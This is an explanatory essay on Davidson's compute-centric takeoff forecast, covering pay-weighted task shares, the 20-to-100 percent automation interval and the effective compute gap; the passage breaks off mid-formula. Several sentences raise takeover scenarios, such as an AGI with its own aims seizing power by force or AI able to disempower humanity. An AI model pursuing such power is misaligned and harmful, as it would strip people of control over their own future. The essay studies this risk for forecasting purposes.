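# Measuring AI takeoff as the time from partial to full automation

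## What it means to time takeoff between two milestones

In discussions of AI's future, "takeoff" means the period in which AI goes from useful but limited to able to replace or surpass human thinking. AI Impacts, an AI forecasting research group, describes it as AI going from a small source of influence in the world to an overwhelming one. Most of the debate is about how long takeoff would last, and guesses have ranged from minutes to centuries.

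Measuring the length of takeoff requires deciding when it begins and ends. The criteria for saying that takeoff has happened are usually ambiguous, as AI Impacts notes, so two forecasters who expect the same events could report different takeoff speeds. One approach is to name two levels of AI capability and measure the time between them. The best-known early attempt is by Tom Davidson at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation since renamed Coefficient Giving. In *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, Davidson (2023) asked how long AI would take to go from being able to automate 20 percent of the world's thinking work to being able to automate all of it.

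In the full *Takeoff speeds report*, Davidson explains why this number matters. If an early system gives clear signs of danger, people have only the rest of the takeoff to act on them. Safety researchers probably do their most useful work on systems that resemble the dangerous ones but aren't yet dangerous, and a fast takeoff leaves few months for that. It also gives rivals less time to catch up, which raises the chance that one company or state ends up far ahead.

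### The general form

Take a lower capability level A and a higher level B. Call the first date on which AI meets the lower level t_A, and the first date on which it meets the higher level t_B. Then

milestone interval = t_B − t_A

If AI met A in March 2030 and B in September 2033, the interval would be three and a half years. The same interval could occur in the 2060s, because it measures only the time between the milestones. But the interval's length and the date of human-level AI are linked. Davidson finds that, for a fixed difficulty of building human-level AI, a longer interval brings it sooner, because limited but capable systems arrive early and speed up research for years.

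Before anyone can subtract one date from the other, the definition has to specify a quantity on which A is lower than B, and a start point and an end point on that quantity.

When milestones are defined by the share of tasks AI can do, the higher one can never come first, because an AI that can do all tasks can also do a fifth of them. Other pairs of milestones might not arrive in the expected order. Davidson mentions, as a possible measure, the time from AI that makes more than 30 percent of world leaders realise that the technology will be transformative to AI that gives whoever controls it a decisive strategic advantage, meaning enough of a lead to dominate the world. But leaders might not realise this until after the second milestone has been reached. Davidson also considers the time from AI that actually adds $10 trillion a year to world output to AI that could kill everyone if it wanted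 to. He thinks slow adoption could delay the first so much that the interval is "plausibly negative".

The start and end points are harder to defend, and Davidson says he knows of no very principled way to choose them. One option he considers is to measure from the first year in which the world economy grows by 5 percent to the first in which it grows by 20 percent (30 percent in his summary). Even an official statistic like this needs some judgement before it can serve as a milestone. World growth has already topped 5 percent in some past years, including 2006, so the rule alone would put the start of takeoff long ago. Davidson therefore has to add that the growth must come mainly from new technology and that recovery from a war or a disaster does not count.

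Another of Davidson's pairs of milestones uses the ratio of the thinking work humans and AI do together to the work humans would do without any AI developed after 2020. The interval runs from when this ratio reaches 2 to when it reaches 10. Davidson likes this measure partly because it does not single out human-level AI as special, though the thresholds of 2 and 10 are still arbitrary.

### Cognitive tasks, AGI and effective compute

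Davidson defines a cognitive task as any part of a job that someone could in principle do remotely or that the human brain does. In his example of a plumber, taking in the sight and sound of the leak, choosing a plan and deciding from second to second what to do next are all cognitive tasks, but physically turning the wrench is not. The term therefore covers nearly all office work and much manual work. AI could perform 100 percent of cognitive tasks even if no robot could do the physical work of fixing a sink.

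Artificial general intelligence (AGI) here means AI that can readily perform about 100 percent of cognitive tasks as well as a human professional. "Readily" means that adapting the workflow would be profitable and would take under a year if organisations made it a priority. AGI need not be a single system. A collection would qualify if one system drafted contracts, another read X-rays, a third planned a plumber's repairs, and others covered the remaining cognitive tasks. A single system that could do everything except medicine would not qualify. Davidson thinks his framework fits a collection of systems better, although he expects a unified system to follow soon after.

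The definition of AGI does not specify how many copies people can run. One copy of an AI that can do every job would not replace the world's workforce, so Davidson defines his main milestones in terms of AI that could readily *automate* tasks, which also requires enough computing power to replace every human doing them.

Davidson forecasts when AI will pass such levels by projecting the growth of effective compute. Developers train an AI model by running very many arithmetic operations, called FLOP (floating-point operations). Because better algorithms get more out of each operation, effective compute multiplies the number of operations used in training by the efficiency of current algorithms relative to those of a base year, here 2020. In Davidson's illustration, one FLOP with 2025 software may be worth ten with 2020 software, so a training run of 10^25 operations in 2025 would count as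 10^26. The number of operations depends on how much money the developer spends and how many operations a dollar buys. If spending, operations per dollar and algorithmic efficiency each doubled, effective compute would rise eightfold.

Because these quantities grow so much, forecasters measure them in orders of magnitude (OOMs), or factors of ten. In a made-up example, Davidson supposes that with 2020 algorithms, some weaker AI would take 10^30 operations to train and AGI would take 10^36. The gap is 6 OOMs, a factor of a million. If the effective compute in the largest training run grew by a little under half an OOM a year, developers would cross that gap in about 13 years.

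Davidson openly makes the large assumption that some amount of computing power, however vast, would have been enough to train AGI with the ideas of 2020, and that every later discovery only reduces the amount needed. If AGI needs a kind of algorithm that older methods could not match with any amount of computing power, then "how many OOMs away is it?" has no answer. One could still date the milestones, but the forecast of the time between them would no longer hold.

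### What AI could do and what it has done

Davidson defines his milestones by what AI *could* automate, whether or not anyone has automated it. He calls the speed at which these capabilities grow "capabilities takeoff" and distinguishes it from "impact takeoff", the speed at which AI's actual effect on the world grows. A capability interval is the time between two levels of what AI could do, while an impact interval is the time between two levels of its actual effect on the economy, military power or some other part of the world.

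Either the capability interval or the impact interval can be the longer of the two. If capabilities shoot up within a year while regulation and safety worries keep advanced AI out of most workplaces, and those barriers then erode over several decades, the capability interval is short and the impact interval is long. In a companion post, *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, Davidson tentatively expects the impact interval to be longer, so long as AI does what its developers intend. He guesses that the capability interval will last about three years, and that going from actual use in 20 percent of economic tasks to more than 95 percent will take about ten. New technologies such as computers usually take decades to show up in growth figures. Workers and organisations that stand to lose their place will try to block deployment, and many people will hesitate to hand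 decisions to machines even when there is evidence that it is safe.

If the barriers instead block weak AI but not strong AI, the impact arrives all at once. A company might use its best systems internally to speed up its own research and release them only once they were superhuman. Very capable AI might persuade regulators, in good faith and with good arguments, to allow its use. In Davidson's extreme case, regulation keeps AI's economic effect near zero until an AGI with its own aims seizes power by force. In the same post, he gives a roughly 15 percent chance that AI will be able to disempower humanity before its economic impact reaches $3 trillion a year, and warns that this figure is especially shaky.

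How closely AI's impact tracks its capabilities also depends on the domain. Davidson expects the two to track fairly closely in AI research, because that work faces fewer regulations and AI companies have strong reasons to use their own tools. The link would be weaker in construction, which needs materials and equipment that AI labour can't replace. His growth model reflects this limit. With unlimited AI labour but the same stock of machines and equipment, world output would rise only about fourfold according to the full report, or about sixfold according to what the summary calls a "wild guess".

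Output is also a poor guide to capability for a purely arithmetical reason. *A “slow takeoff” might still look fast* splits the economy into a part that AI drives and a part that it does not. While the AI part is tiny, even rapid growth in it barely changes total output, so equal proportional increases in AI's contribution can look like a long lull followed by a sudden jump. Suppose the rest of the economy produces 100 units a year and AI produces 0.1. When AI's output grows tenfold, to 1, total output rises by less than 1 percent. The next tenfold increase adds about 9 percent, and the one after that adds more than 80 percent.

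Davidson thinks impact is probably the more important question, but he mostly forecasts capability, because forecasting impact requires all the same assumptions plus others about regulation, equipment and the practical work of adoption. Capability is harder to measure, since statisticians publish world output every year but nobody publishes the share of cognitive tasks that AI could readily perform. He also concedes some risk that such quantities are artefacts of his growth model.

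### Starting below human level

Older measures define takeoff speed differently. Nick Bostrom, as *Superintelligence 6* summarises his book *Superintelligence*, timed the transition from human-level machine intelligence to radical superintelligence, and called it fast if it took minutes to days, moderate if it took months or years, and slow if it took decades or centuries. Paul Christiano used world output, and called takeoff slow if output doubled over some complete four-year interval before the first one-year interval in which it doubled.

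Christiano measures impact, which has the drawbacks just described. Davidson differs from Bostrom on where the uncertainty lies. He argues that by the time AI matches human professionals at every kind of work, there will be enough computing power to run many copies of it, and they could increase the research effort on AI software more than tenfold. In 2023, human effort alone was doubling that software's efficiency roughly every year. So he expects the step from AGI to superintelligence to take less than a year unless people deliberately slow it down. The pace of progress before AGI is much harder to predict. AI with huge advantages at some tasks and none at others might do a large part of the world's work long before it could do the rest. But jobs are hard to split between a person and a machine, so AI that can take over a worthwhile part of them might be nearly good enough to take over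 the whole. Davidson therefore starts measuring from AI that falls short of humans overall but already matters enormously, and he thinks a fast takeoff, if there is one, will most likely begin there.

This is a reasonable bet, but it could be wrong. Davidson himself notes that progress could be slower than expected in the year after AGI, because software improvements may have become much harder to find by then or because researchers may have to wait for expensive experiments and months-long training runs. The notes in *Superintelligence 6* also argue that Bostrom's case for a rapid climb past human level is unpersuasive as it stands. If these doubts are right, much of the uncertainty about takeoff concerns progress beyond human level, which a measure that ends at AGI leaves out.

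The best-known milestones are now of two kinds. Davidson's are based on the share of paid cognitive tasks that AI could do. The others are steps in the automation of AI research. AI 2027, a forecast scenario from April 2025, starts from a superhuman coder, an AI that matches the best human programmers in AI research while working much faster and in many copies, and ends at superintelligence. The AI Futures Model, from December 2025, takes a similar approach with revised milestones. A milestone in AI research automation doesn't correspond to a fixed share of tasks. An AI that writes all of a company's code may still be unable to do most of the work in a hospital, and Davidson expects AI to be able to automate AI research before it can automate the wider economy.

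## The 20 percent and 100 percent automation milestones

Davidson's main measure is the time from when AI could readily automate 20 percent of cognitive tasks to when it could readily automate all of them. Cognitive tasks vary widely and include proofreading a document, checking a mathematical proof and deciding how to mend a leak. To define 20 percent of them, Davidson has to give each task a weight.

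### Weighting tasks by pay

Davidson weights each task by its economic value in 2020, which he measures by how much people earned while doing it. For one person, that is the time she spent on the task multiplied by her hourly pay. If a clinic manager who earns $50 an hour spends ten hours a week on the accounts, $500 of her weekly pay goes towards the weight of bookkeeping. The *Takeoff speeds report* adds this up over everyone:

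weight of task T = total pay earned doing T ÷ total pay earned

The share of tasks that AI can perform is the sum of those tasks' weights. The total pay used as the denominator for these weights must exclude pay for purely physical labour, such as a plumber turning a wrench. Otherwise AI could perform every cognitive task and still fall short of 100 percent.

Suppose an economy has 1,300 workers, each of whom spent the whole of 2020 on one of five cognitive tasks.

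| Task | Workers | Pay per worker | Total pay | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answering customer emails | 200 | $40,000 | $8 million | 8% |
| Bookkeeping | 200 | $60,000 | $12 million | 12% |
| Planning building work | 200 | $100,000 | $20 million | 20% |
| Teaching | 500 | $60,000 | $30 million | 30% |
| Diagnosing patients | 200 | $150,000 | $30 million | 30% |

Answering the emails and keeping the books are two of the five tasks, and 31 percent of the workers do them. An AI that can do both can perform only 20 percent of cognitive tasks under Davidson's weighting, because those workers earn less than average. An AI that could only plan building work would also reach 20 percent, so two AIs with no skill in common could meet the same milestone.

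Weighting by pay appeals to Davidson partly because it fits well with economists' models of automation. It gives no weight to unpaid work, such as looking after one's own children, however hard that work may be for AI.

### What "readily" requires

AI can "readily" perform a task if the work of adopting it would pay for itself and take less than a year. Suppose an AI keeps accurate books as long as every receipt arrives in a standard digital form. If firms could switch to such receipts in six months, and the savings would cover the cost, AI can readily perform bookkeeping. If the switch would take three years, the same AI would not meet the definition.

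This condition matters because most work needs some rearranging before AI can do it. Brynjolfsson (2018), whom Davidson cites, found that most occupations include some tasks suited to machine learning, but that it could take over few occupations entirely and that getting the benefit usually means redesigning jobs. AI can therefore meet a milestone by reducing the need for rearrangement. For example, if AI learns to read crumpled paper receipts, firms don't have to switch to digital ones before using it for bookkeeping. Bookkeeping then counts as a task AI can readily perform, even if AI has become no better at the accounts themselves.

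The one-year limit applies to the time adoption would need, even if adoption actually takes longer. Davidson uses the same limit at both milestones, so the interval between them reflects progress in AI rather than a change in how much adoption work he allows for.

### Performing a task and automating it

Automating a task also requires enough computing power to replace everyone who does it, so AI can pass the two thresholds years apart. In the invented economy, the emails and the bookkeeping each employ 200 people. Suppose that AI becomes able to readily perform both tasks in 2030, that one copy does as much work as one person, and that the available chips can run 150 copies. AI can then perform 20 percent of cognitive tasks but cannot yet automate any of them. In 2031 the chips can run 300 copies, enough to take over either task but not both, so AI could automate 12 percent at most. In 2032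 they can run 450 copies, enough to replace all 400 workers, and AI passes the 20 percent automation milestone two years after it could first perform the work.

The comparison is between amounts of output, not numbers of workers. If people worldwide write a billion emails a day, Davidson says, AI has to be able to write more than a billion equally productive ones. The output AI has to match can also rise as automation proceeds. If the 400 people who once did the emails and the books all become teachers, AI that learns to teach must match the output of 900 teachers instead of 500, although teaching keeps its 2020 weight of 30 percent.

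In Davidson's simulations, the distinction between performing and automating usually shifts the interval by less than a year. Training a very capable AI takes so much computing power that, by the time developers have enough to do it, the world can usually run a great many copies. This is less true if AGI takes little computing power to train. A developer might then have a system that could do every job but too few chips to run all the copies needed.

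### Why 20 percent, and what it is worth

Davidson calls the choice of 20 percent "fairly arbitrary", but he gives reasons for not starting much lower or higher. A few isolated successes, such as automated driving, could bring AI to 5 percent. By 50 percent, AI may already be having roughly transformative effects, so a measure that began there would miss much of the change it is meant to time. These are good reasons to avoid the extremes, but they don't show that 20 percent is a better starting point than 15 or 30.

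A rough calculation turns the percentage into money. World output was about $100 trillion a year when Davidson wrote, and about half of it went to pay for human labour. Twenty percent of that half is

$100 trillion × 0.5 × 0.2 = $10 trillion a year

By the same arithmetic, 1 percent of cognitive tasks is worth about $500 billion a year, 5 percent about $2.5 trillion and 50 percent about $25 trillion. Davidson wants a start point higher than 5 percent because an AI success worth $2.5 trillion a year, though large, would be weak evidence that AI was close to doing other kinds of work if it all came from driving.

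The $10 trillion is what AI *could* add if organisations used it wherever doing so was profitable. The figure makes most sense if the people AI replaces find other work of about the same value, so that the economy gains AI's output without losing theirs. Davidson thinks the figure is a bit high in one respect, because many of the tasks it covers are partly physical and AI would do only the thinking. It may be too low in other respects, because AI costs less to run and so will probably do more of each task than the people it replaces did, and because it will also speed up investment and technological progress. People will probably spend a smaller share of their income on a task once AI has taken it over, but Davidson's figure is for the gain in total output, which remains when the task becomes cheap.

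In *Takeoff speed report, reviewer questions*, David Schneider-Joseph asked Davidson to define the start point clearly and consistently. The complaint is fair, because when Davidson discusses AI's actual impact on the economy, for example, he counts it as significant at about $5 trillion a year, half the value of his main start point. To spare readers an extra concept, Schneider-Joseph suggested that takeoff might begin at "wake-up", the moment in Davidson's model when the world recognises AI's economic and strategic potential and investment speeds up. This would also tie the start to an event that matters within the model, but someone would still have to decide how much AI must do before wake-up occurs.

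Davidson avoids the problem in another way, by reporting the pace of AI progress at fixed times before full automation, which requires defining only an end point. In his simulations, the median time for AI software to double in efficiency is 2.4 years when full automation is five years away, and 0.2 years when it is one year away.

### The end point

At the 100 percent milestone, AI could collectively replace all human cognitive output, whether or not anyone uses it that way. In the invented economy, AI would have to be able to do all five tasks and produce more than all 1,300 workers do. AI could still reach the milestone if the law banned it from classrooms and hospitals, because on the most natural reading "readily" covers engineering and changes to workflow but not the law.

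Unlike the start date, the end date depends on the hardest tasks. AI can reach 20 percent by automating whichever tasks turn out to be easiest, and if it fails at one, it can make up the difference with others. But an AI that can do everything in the invented economy except diagnose patients stays at 70 percent until it learns to do that too. Davidson often writes of AI that can do *approximately* all cognitive tasks, which allows for a few exceptions, but it's unclear how many. If a small group of tasks took a decade longer to automate than the rest, people could disagree by nearly a decade about when takeoff had ended.

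Davidson chose full automation as a milestone partly because he thinks AI could by then very likely disempower humanity for good if it wanted to. But in setting out the strongest case for a fast takeoff, he argues that AI that could kill everyone would probably arrive before that milestone, and that AI that could give clear warning of the danger would probably arrive after the 20 percent one. If he is right, people would have less time to act on a warning than the interval between the milestones suggests.

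### A basket of tasks fixed in 2020

In notes to the summary, which Open Philanthropy published, Davidson himself lists weaknesses in the percentage. One is that the economy has no fixed set of tasks. New ones keep appearing, and AI will help create them.

Still, fixing the weights at their 2020 values keeps the share from falling just because AI has taken over tasks. Suppose that in the invented economy AI takes over the emails and the bookkeeping, and the people who did them move to other work, so nobody earns anything for those two tasks. If Davidson used each year's pay, both tasks would have a weight of zero, and the AI that had just taken over a fifth of the economy's thinking work would count as able to do none of it.

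But a fixed basket leaves out work that did not exist in 2020. Suppose 100 people in the invented economy now earn their living by checking the AI's accounts for fraud, which AI can't do. AI could still meet the milestone under the weighting formula by doing 100 percent of the 2020 tasks, but it couldn't replace all human cognitive output, as Davidson's description of the end point requires. The two definitions agree only if AI can also do whatever new work people have taken up. That seems likely for an AI that can already do everything people did in 2020, but the formula doesn't guarantee it.

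Schneider-Joseph points out a different omission, which is new kinds of thinking work that humans could never do. He expects AI to contribute to the economy through such work before it can do everything humans do. Since nobody earned anything for this work in 2020, it adds nothing to the percentage, and AI might create trillions of dollars of value this way and still be some distance from 20 percent. The Gradient's *Why transformative artificial intelligence is really, really hard to achieve* argues more generally that any predetermined list of tasks is risky, because AI's impact may depend on tasks that people aren't aware of.

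The choice of 2020 is open to doubt because machines had already made translation cheap by then, so people's earnings from translation may understate how much the work once mattered. Schneider-Joseph proposed repeating the analysis with weights from 2000 or 2010 to see whether the model's predictions would change. With older weights, tasks that computers have since made cheap would count for more, and AI would presumably reach 20 percent earlier. He offered this test as one of several ways to check the model and said he was "not in love with" any of them.

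How much this matters depends on when takeoff happens. The work people did in 2020 is a reasonable guide to the work they will do in 2030, but a much worse guide to work in the 2060s, if the milestones fall that late.

### The cost of AI labour

Davidson leaves the running cost of AI out of the percentage because he expects AI to be cheaper than a person by the time it can do the person's work. When he was writing, renting an A100, an Nvidia chip that carried out about 10^14 operations a second, cost about $1 an hour. A standard median estimate for the human brain is 10^15 operations a second, so ten chips would match a brain for about $10 an hour. That is half the $20 an hour earned by the people who answer emails in the invented economy, where a working year is 2,000 hours. Davidson also expected the price of computing power to keep falling.

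Davidson himself wonders how meaningful it is to compare a brain with a chip this way. Schneider-Joseph doesn't much trust such comparisons either, but he suspects AI may need less compute than they suggest. He would not be surprised if artificial networks could do what the brain does with 1 percent as many connections as the cortex has.

Davidson gives two caveats that point the other way. If AI is adding trillions of dollars to the economy, demand for chips could push their price back up. The first AI that can do a valuable task may also be very expensive to run, and become cheaper only later. For example, if an AI needed a hundred times as much computing power to do bookkeeping as Davidson's estimate allows, it would cost $1,000 an hour, and no firm would use it for a job that pays $30 an hour. AI would be able to do the task years before anyone had a reason to use it. Davidson accepts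 that in such a case it would be more meaningful to track when automation becomes profitable.

Developers can often make up for a less capable model by letting it use more computing power on each task. Schneider-Joseph thinks they are so likely to do this that Davidson's simulation should include the trade-off by default. If they do, new AI skills will normally be expensive to use at first, and AI may be able to do 20 percent of tasks well before it can do them at a price worth paying. The simplest fix would be to extend the profit condition in "readily" to cover the cost of running the AI as well as the cost of reorganising the work around it.

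### What counts as one task

Tasks have no natural unit. Writing a report is a task, but so are finding the facts for it, drafting a paragraph and choosing a word. Weighting tasks by pay partly solves this problem. If an economist splits bookkeeping into ten smaller tasks, their weights still add up to 12 percent, so nobody can raise AI's share just by listing more tasks.

How tasks are split does matter when AI can do only some of the pieces. Suppose bookkeepers spend half their paid time entering figures and half working out why the figures don't match, and AI can do only the first. AI gets no credit if bookkeeping counts as a single task, because it can't do the whole task, but it gets credit for 6 percent if bookkeeping counts as two. Davidson avoids this problem of partial performance by using the smallest subtasks, each of which AI either can or can't do.

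This makes the definition consistent, but the smallest pieces of a job are often hard to separate. A bookkeeper may notice the mismatch *while* entering the figures, leaving no clear way to divide her pay between the two tasks. Handing over one piece may also cost more than it saves until AI can take over the pieces around it. Davidson acknowledges that his model leaves out the possibility that AI's ability to do a task depends on whether people have already automated "nearby" tasks. If such dependence is common, the share that AI can readily perform could stay low for a long time and then jump as clusters of small tasks become worth handing over at once.

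### Whether the share exists outside the model

Davidson took the percentage from the Full Takeoff Model, his simulation of how AI automates research and the wider economy. *Description of the Full Takeoff Model* describes it as a model of economic growth that helps estimate how long the economy will take to go from partial to total automation. In the simulation, the size of the largest training run determines which tasks AI can do, so the percentage has an exact value on every date. There is no such exact figure for the real economy, although Davidson expects the quantities in his model to have meaningful real-world counterparts.

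Davidson counts a task as automated once AI produces enough that everyone who did the task would be better off working on something else. When that happens depends on how the model represents wages and the value of other work, which is why he notes that his figures are "model dependent." A different model of the economy could give a different date for the same AI and the same number of chips.

The share is hard to measure, but researchers could in principle estimate it by choosing a sample of paid tasks, finding out what people earned doing them in 2020, and testing whether AI could take them over within a year. They would have to make many judgement calls, especially about what firms could do if they made automation a priority, but the question of what share AI could automate has an answer whether or not Davidson's model is right.

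The Gradient avoids the difficulty by defining transformative AI by its observed effect on the economy, and treats productivity growth as almost by definition the sign that a technology is doing useful work efficiently. This effect is much easier to check, but it can lag years behind what AI could do. It can still be used to test claims about the 20 percent milestone. By definition, AI that has reached the milestone could add about $10 trillion a year to output, at a profit to the organisations that adopt it and with less than a year of preparation. If output had barely grown five years after someone claimed that AI had passed the milestone, either something such as regulation would have to be holding firms back, or AI could not readily do the work.

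## The effective compute gap between partial and full automation

Davidson's milestones are shares of tasks, but developers can't buy a share of tasks. They can buy chips and improve algorithms, and so raise effective compute. To forecast the time between the milestones, Davidson first estimates how much more effective compute it takes to train the later AI than the earlier one:

effective compute gap = effective compute needed to train AGI ÷ effective compute needed to train AI that can readily perform 20 percent of cognitive tasks

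He calls this ratio the effective FLOP gap. In his central case, with 2020 algorithms, the weaker AI takes 10^32 operations to train and AGI takes 10^36, a gap of 4 orders of magnitude. He considers gaps from about 1 order of magnitude (ten times as much effective compute) to about 8 (a hundred million times as much) plausible.

Davidson illustrates the gap with an image from the roboticist Hans Moravec, in which human skills form a landscape and AI's ability is water rising over it. Tasks that are easy for AI lie in the valleys and hard ones on the peaks. If each task's area is proportional to what people earned from it in 2020, the gap is how far the water must rise from the level that covers a fifth of the land to the level that covers the highest peak.

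The gap is a ratio, so it doesn't depend on the base year as long as better algorithms help both training runs equally. If algorithms become ten times as efficient, the two requirements fall to 10^31 and 10^35 ordinary operations, and the gap is still 4 OOMs. A discovery that helps only the larger run shrinks the gap.

### What the estimate rests on

In the *Takeoff speeds report*, Davidson ranks the size of the gap second, after the training requirement for AGI, among inputs that are both very important and very uncertain. He gives each of eight considerations a weight from 1 to 5.

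| Consideration | Gap it suggests | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Training requirement for AGI | Under 12 OOMs | 5 |
| Limits of the AI of 2022 | Under 9 OOMs | 3 |
| Improvement within one kind of task | About 5 OOMs | 3 |
| Differences between kinds of task | About 5 OOMs | 4 |
| Brain size in animals | About 3 OOMs | 2 |
| Brain size and IQ in humans | 2 to 3 OOMs | 3 |
| Difficulty of partly automating jobs | Smaller, no figure | 4 |
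| Horizon length | More than 5 OOMs | 2 |

The training requirement for AGI limits the size of the gap. The largest training run in mid-2022 used about 3 × 10^24 operations, and the resulting AI could not readily perform 20 percent of cognitive tasks. If AGI takes 10^36, the gap must be less than 12 OOMs. (Davidson's summary gives 7.5, which doesn't follow from these numbers.) The 10^36 figure is a guess. Davidson started from Bio Anchors, a 2020 report in which Ajeya Cotra used comparisons with brains and evolution to estimate the compute needed for transformative AI. He then added one OOM because he thinks AGI is harder to build. If AGI needed only 10^30 operations, the gap could be no more than about 5.5 OOMs.

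The upper limit on the gap is lower if the AI of 2022 was far short of the first milestone. Davidson thought that even a training run about 300 times larger, at 10^27, would not produce AI that could readily perform 20 percent of tasks, which leaves a gap of at most 9 OOMs. He based this mostly on his impressions from using language models and reading papers about how they improve with scale. He also made a rough extrapolation from the value AI added, which was doubling about every two years while training runs grew tenfold in the same time. If AI could do 1 percent of cognitive tasks in 2022, it needed more than four doublings to reach 20 percent, and so more than four OOMs of extra training. That would put the first milestone above 3 × 10^28 and the gap below 7.5 OOMs, but Davidson took the growth in value from market estimates that he couldn't vouch for.

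To judge how much a given increase in training improves ability, Davidson compared two OpenAI language models, GPT-2 and GPT-3. He estimates that GPT-3, which was clearly much better, took about 300 times as much effective compute, or 2.5 orders of magnitude (OOMs). He guesses that once AI can do 20 percent of language tasks, two more improvements of that size would let it do all of them, which implies a gap of about 5 OOMs. He lowers the figure to 4 because later research showed that developers could have achieved the same improvement with less compute by balancing model size and data better. He then raises it back to 5 because cognitive tasks are more varied than language tasks. The guess about two more improvements is the weak point because, as Davidson admits, people may be bad at noticing differences in intelligence between systems that are all much less intelligent than they are.

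The board game Go allows a firmer comparison with humans. About 2,800 Elo points separate an intermediate amateur from the best player in the world, and each doubling of training added 300 to 700 points to DeepMind's AlphaGo. Crossing the human range would therefore take between four and nine doublings, or only 1 to 3 OOMs. But Go is a single game, and improving at one task is easier than improving at every task people are paid to do.

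To account for differences between tasks, Davidson uses Lukas Finnveden's extrapolations of how later GPT models would score on various benchmarks. The models pass 90 percent on the easiest benchmark about 4 to 5 OOMs before they do on the hardest. Davidson reduces this to 3, partly because developers now get more from each OOM. Davidson then adds 2 because researchers had picked benchmarks of about the right difficulty for the models at the time, whereas paid work isn't selected this way. How a system learns can also matter. AlphaStar, which plays the video game StarCraft II, is about the same size as the first GPT model but took about 4 OOMs more compute to train. If some jobs need AI that learns by playing, as AlphaStar did, while others need only a language model, the gap could be very wide.

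Evidence from human brain size suggests a much smaller gap. Studies suggest that a 10 percent larger brain goes with about 4.5 more IQ points. At that rate, 24 increases of 10 percent would make a brain about ten times as large and add about 110 points, enough to go from an IQ of 45 to 155. Davidson supposes that this would take someone from doing less than 20 percent of economic tasks to doing nearly all of them. An AI model ten times as large also needs about ten times as much data, so training it takes 100 times as much compute, and the gap is 2 OOMs. But people with bigger brains don't get more experience to learn from, and without the extra data the gap is only 1 OOM. Either figure would halve if the IQ range were 70 to 125 instead.

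Comparisons between species give a similar range. Human brains are about three times as large as chimpanzee brains, and perhaps three times as efficient, which suggests a gap of 1 to 2 OOMs. Davidson doesn't rule out that rats could do a fifth of cognitive tasks if they were bred for it, in which case the gap would be 4 to 6 OOMs.

The extrapolation from IQ goes far beyond the brains anyone has studied. A deeper problem is that an animal or person with low general ability is weak at most things, while AI can be superhuman at one task and useless at another. A pocket calculator can multiply seven-digit numbers, which someone with an IQ of 45 can't do in their head. AI might therefore be able to do 20 percent of tasks long before it has anything like general intelligence.

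The difficulty of partly automating jobs, by contrast, narrows the gap by raising the first milestone towards the second. In a toy example, Davidson imagines 100 basic tasks, of which every job needs 90. AI is no use in a job until it can do 80 of its 90 tasks. If AI learns the basic tasks in random order, it will be able to do about 89 of the 100 before it is useful in a typical job, and by then it is close to doing every job in full. The one-year limit in "readily" strengthens this effect, because firms have no time for long reorganisations that would let weaker AI help. The numbers in the example are invented, so it is unclear how much the gap shrinks.

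Horizon length, another idea from Bio Anchors, is how long a model has to work on each training example before developers can tell whether a change to it was an improvement. Suppose AI could learn a fifth of cognitive tasks from ten-second examples but needed month-long examples for the rest. Each month-long example would take about 260,000 times as much compute as a ten-second one, so the gap would exceed 5 OOMs. Davidson gives this little weight because he doubts how useful the concept is and doesn't know whether the weaker AI would train on shorter examples than AGI.

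He chose his figure of 4 OOMs by judgement rather than calculating it from the weights. He thinks a gap below 2 OOMs is too small given how AI has improved with training, and one far above 5 is too large given how human IQ varies with brain size. His estimate also depends on how difficult AGI is. If AGI takes 10^30 operations, he expects a gap of 2 to 3 OOMs, and if it takes 10^38 or more, he expects 5 to 6. When he runs his model many times with different inputs, large gaps aren't possible in the cases where AGI is easy, which lowers the median to about 3.3 OOMs.

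The evidence from brains probably deserves less weight than the evidence from AI, because the gap depends more on how much tasks differ in difficulty than on the growth of general ability. This is a reason to expect a gap above 4, unless partial automation turns out to be very hard.

### Later evidence on how unevenly AI improves

These were guesses from 2022 and 2023, and nobody can check them directly until AI has passed both milestones. Later research provides some evidence on whether AI gains tasks one group at a time or improves at most of them together.

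In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) tested 41 language models on more than 6,000 tasks from a US Department of Labor list of what people do in each occupation. People with experience of the work gave more than 60,000 ratings of the models' work, on a scale where 7 out of 9 means that a manager would accept it without edits. The models met this standard 60 percent of the time. Longer tasks were only slightly harder. At that average, the success rate is about 6.6 percentage points lower for a task that takes a person ten times as long.

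Differences between fields were also modest. Success rates ranged from 49.8 percent in legal work to 69.0 percent in installation, maintenance and repair, and were rising by roughly 8 to 10 percentage points a year. At that pace, the weakest field was about two years behind the strongest. If AI gets better at most work at once, it will become reliable enough to take over many tasks at about the same time, which suggests a fairly small effective compute gap.

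That conclusion applies only to some tasks. Mertens and colleagues used GPT-4 to select text-based tasks on which a language model could save at least 10 percent of the time. This left out much of the work that is hardest for language models, and AI can't reach 100 percent until it can do the hardest work. A field's average can also hide tasks that AI nearly always fails.

Their comparison of large and small models raises a problem for the idea of effective compute. Models with more than 100 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets) did better than smaller ones mainly on short tasks. Newer models did better than older ones by about the same amount at every task length. Davidson's framework treats bigger training runs and better algorithms as interchangeable, but if scale helps most with short tasks and newer methods help with tasks of every length, the size of the gap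 depends on whether developers cross it with bigger training runs or better algorithms. The evidence isn't decisive, because model size is not the same as training compute, and newer models may have had more training as well as better algorithms.

Another study, *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026), gives some support to Moravec's picture of a single water level. It compares the compute used in pre-training, the first and broadest stage of training, with the best scores that models reached after further training. Those scores rose steadily with compute, though the benefit of the further training varied by task. When the researchers split benchmark results into several underlying factors, only one rose clearly with compute. This suggests that more training mainly raises one general ability. A task that depends heavily on another factor could stay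 out of reach for much longer than its place in the landscape suggests.

### From compute to a share of tasks

The two training requirements specify only the compute at which AI can do 20 percent and 100 percent of tasks. A simulation also needs a rule for the levels in between, because AI that can do half of all research tasks speeds up progress towards the rest. The simplest rule is that every OOM adds the same share of tasks. Davidson's central case covers 80 percentage points in 4 OOMs, so under this rule each OOM adds 20 points. AI could do 40 percent of tasks at 10^33, 60 percent at 10^34 and 80 percent at 10^35.

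Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, uses this kind of rule in its own model of automation and economic growth, *GATE* (2025). Below a certain amount of effective compute, S, the share of tasks that AI can do stays at its initial level, f₀. Above a higher amount, T, the share is 100 percent. Between the two, for effective compute C,

share = f₀ + (1 − f₀) × (log C − log S) ÷ (log T − log S)

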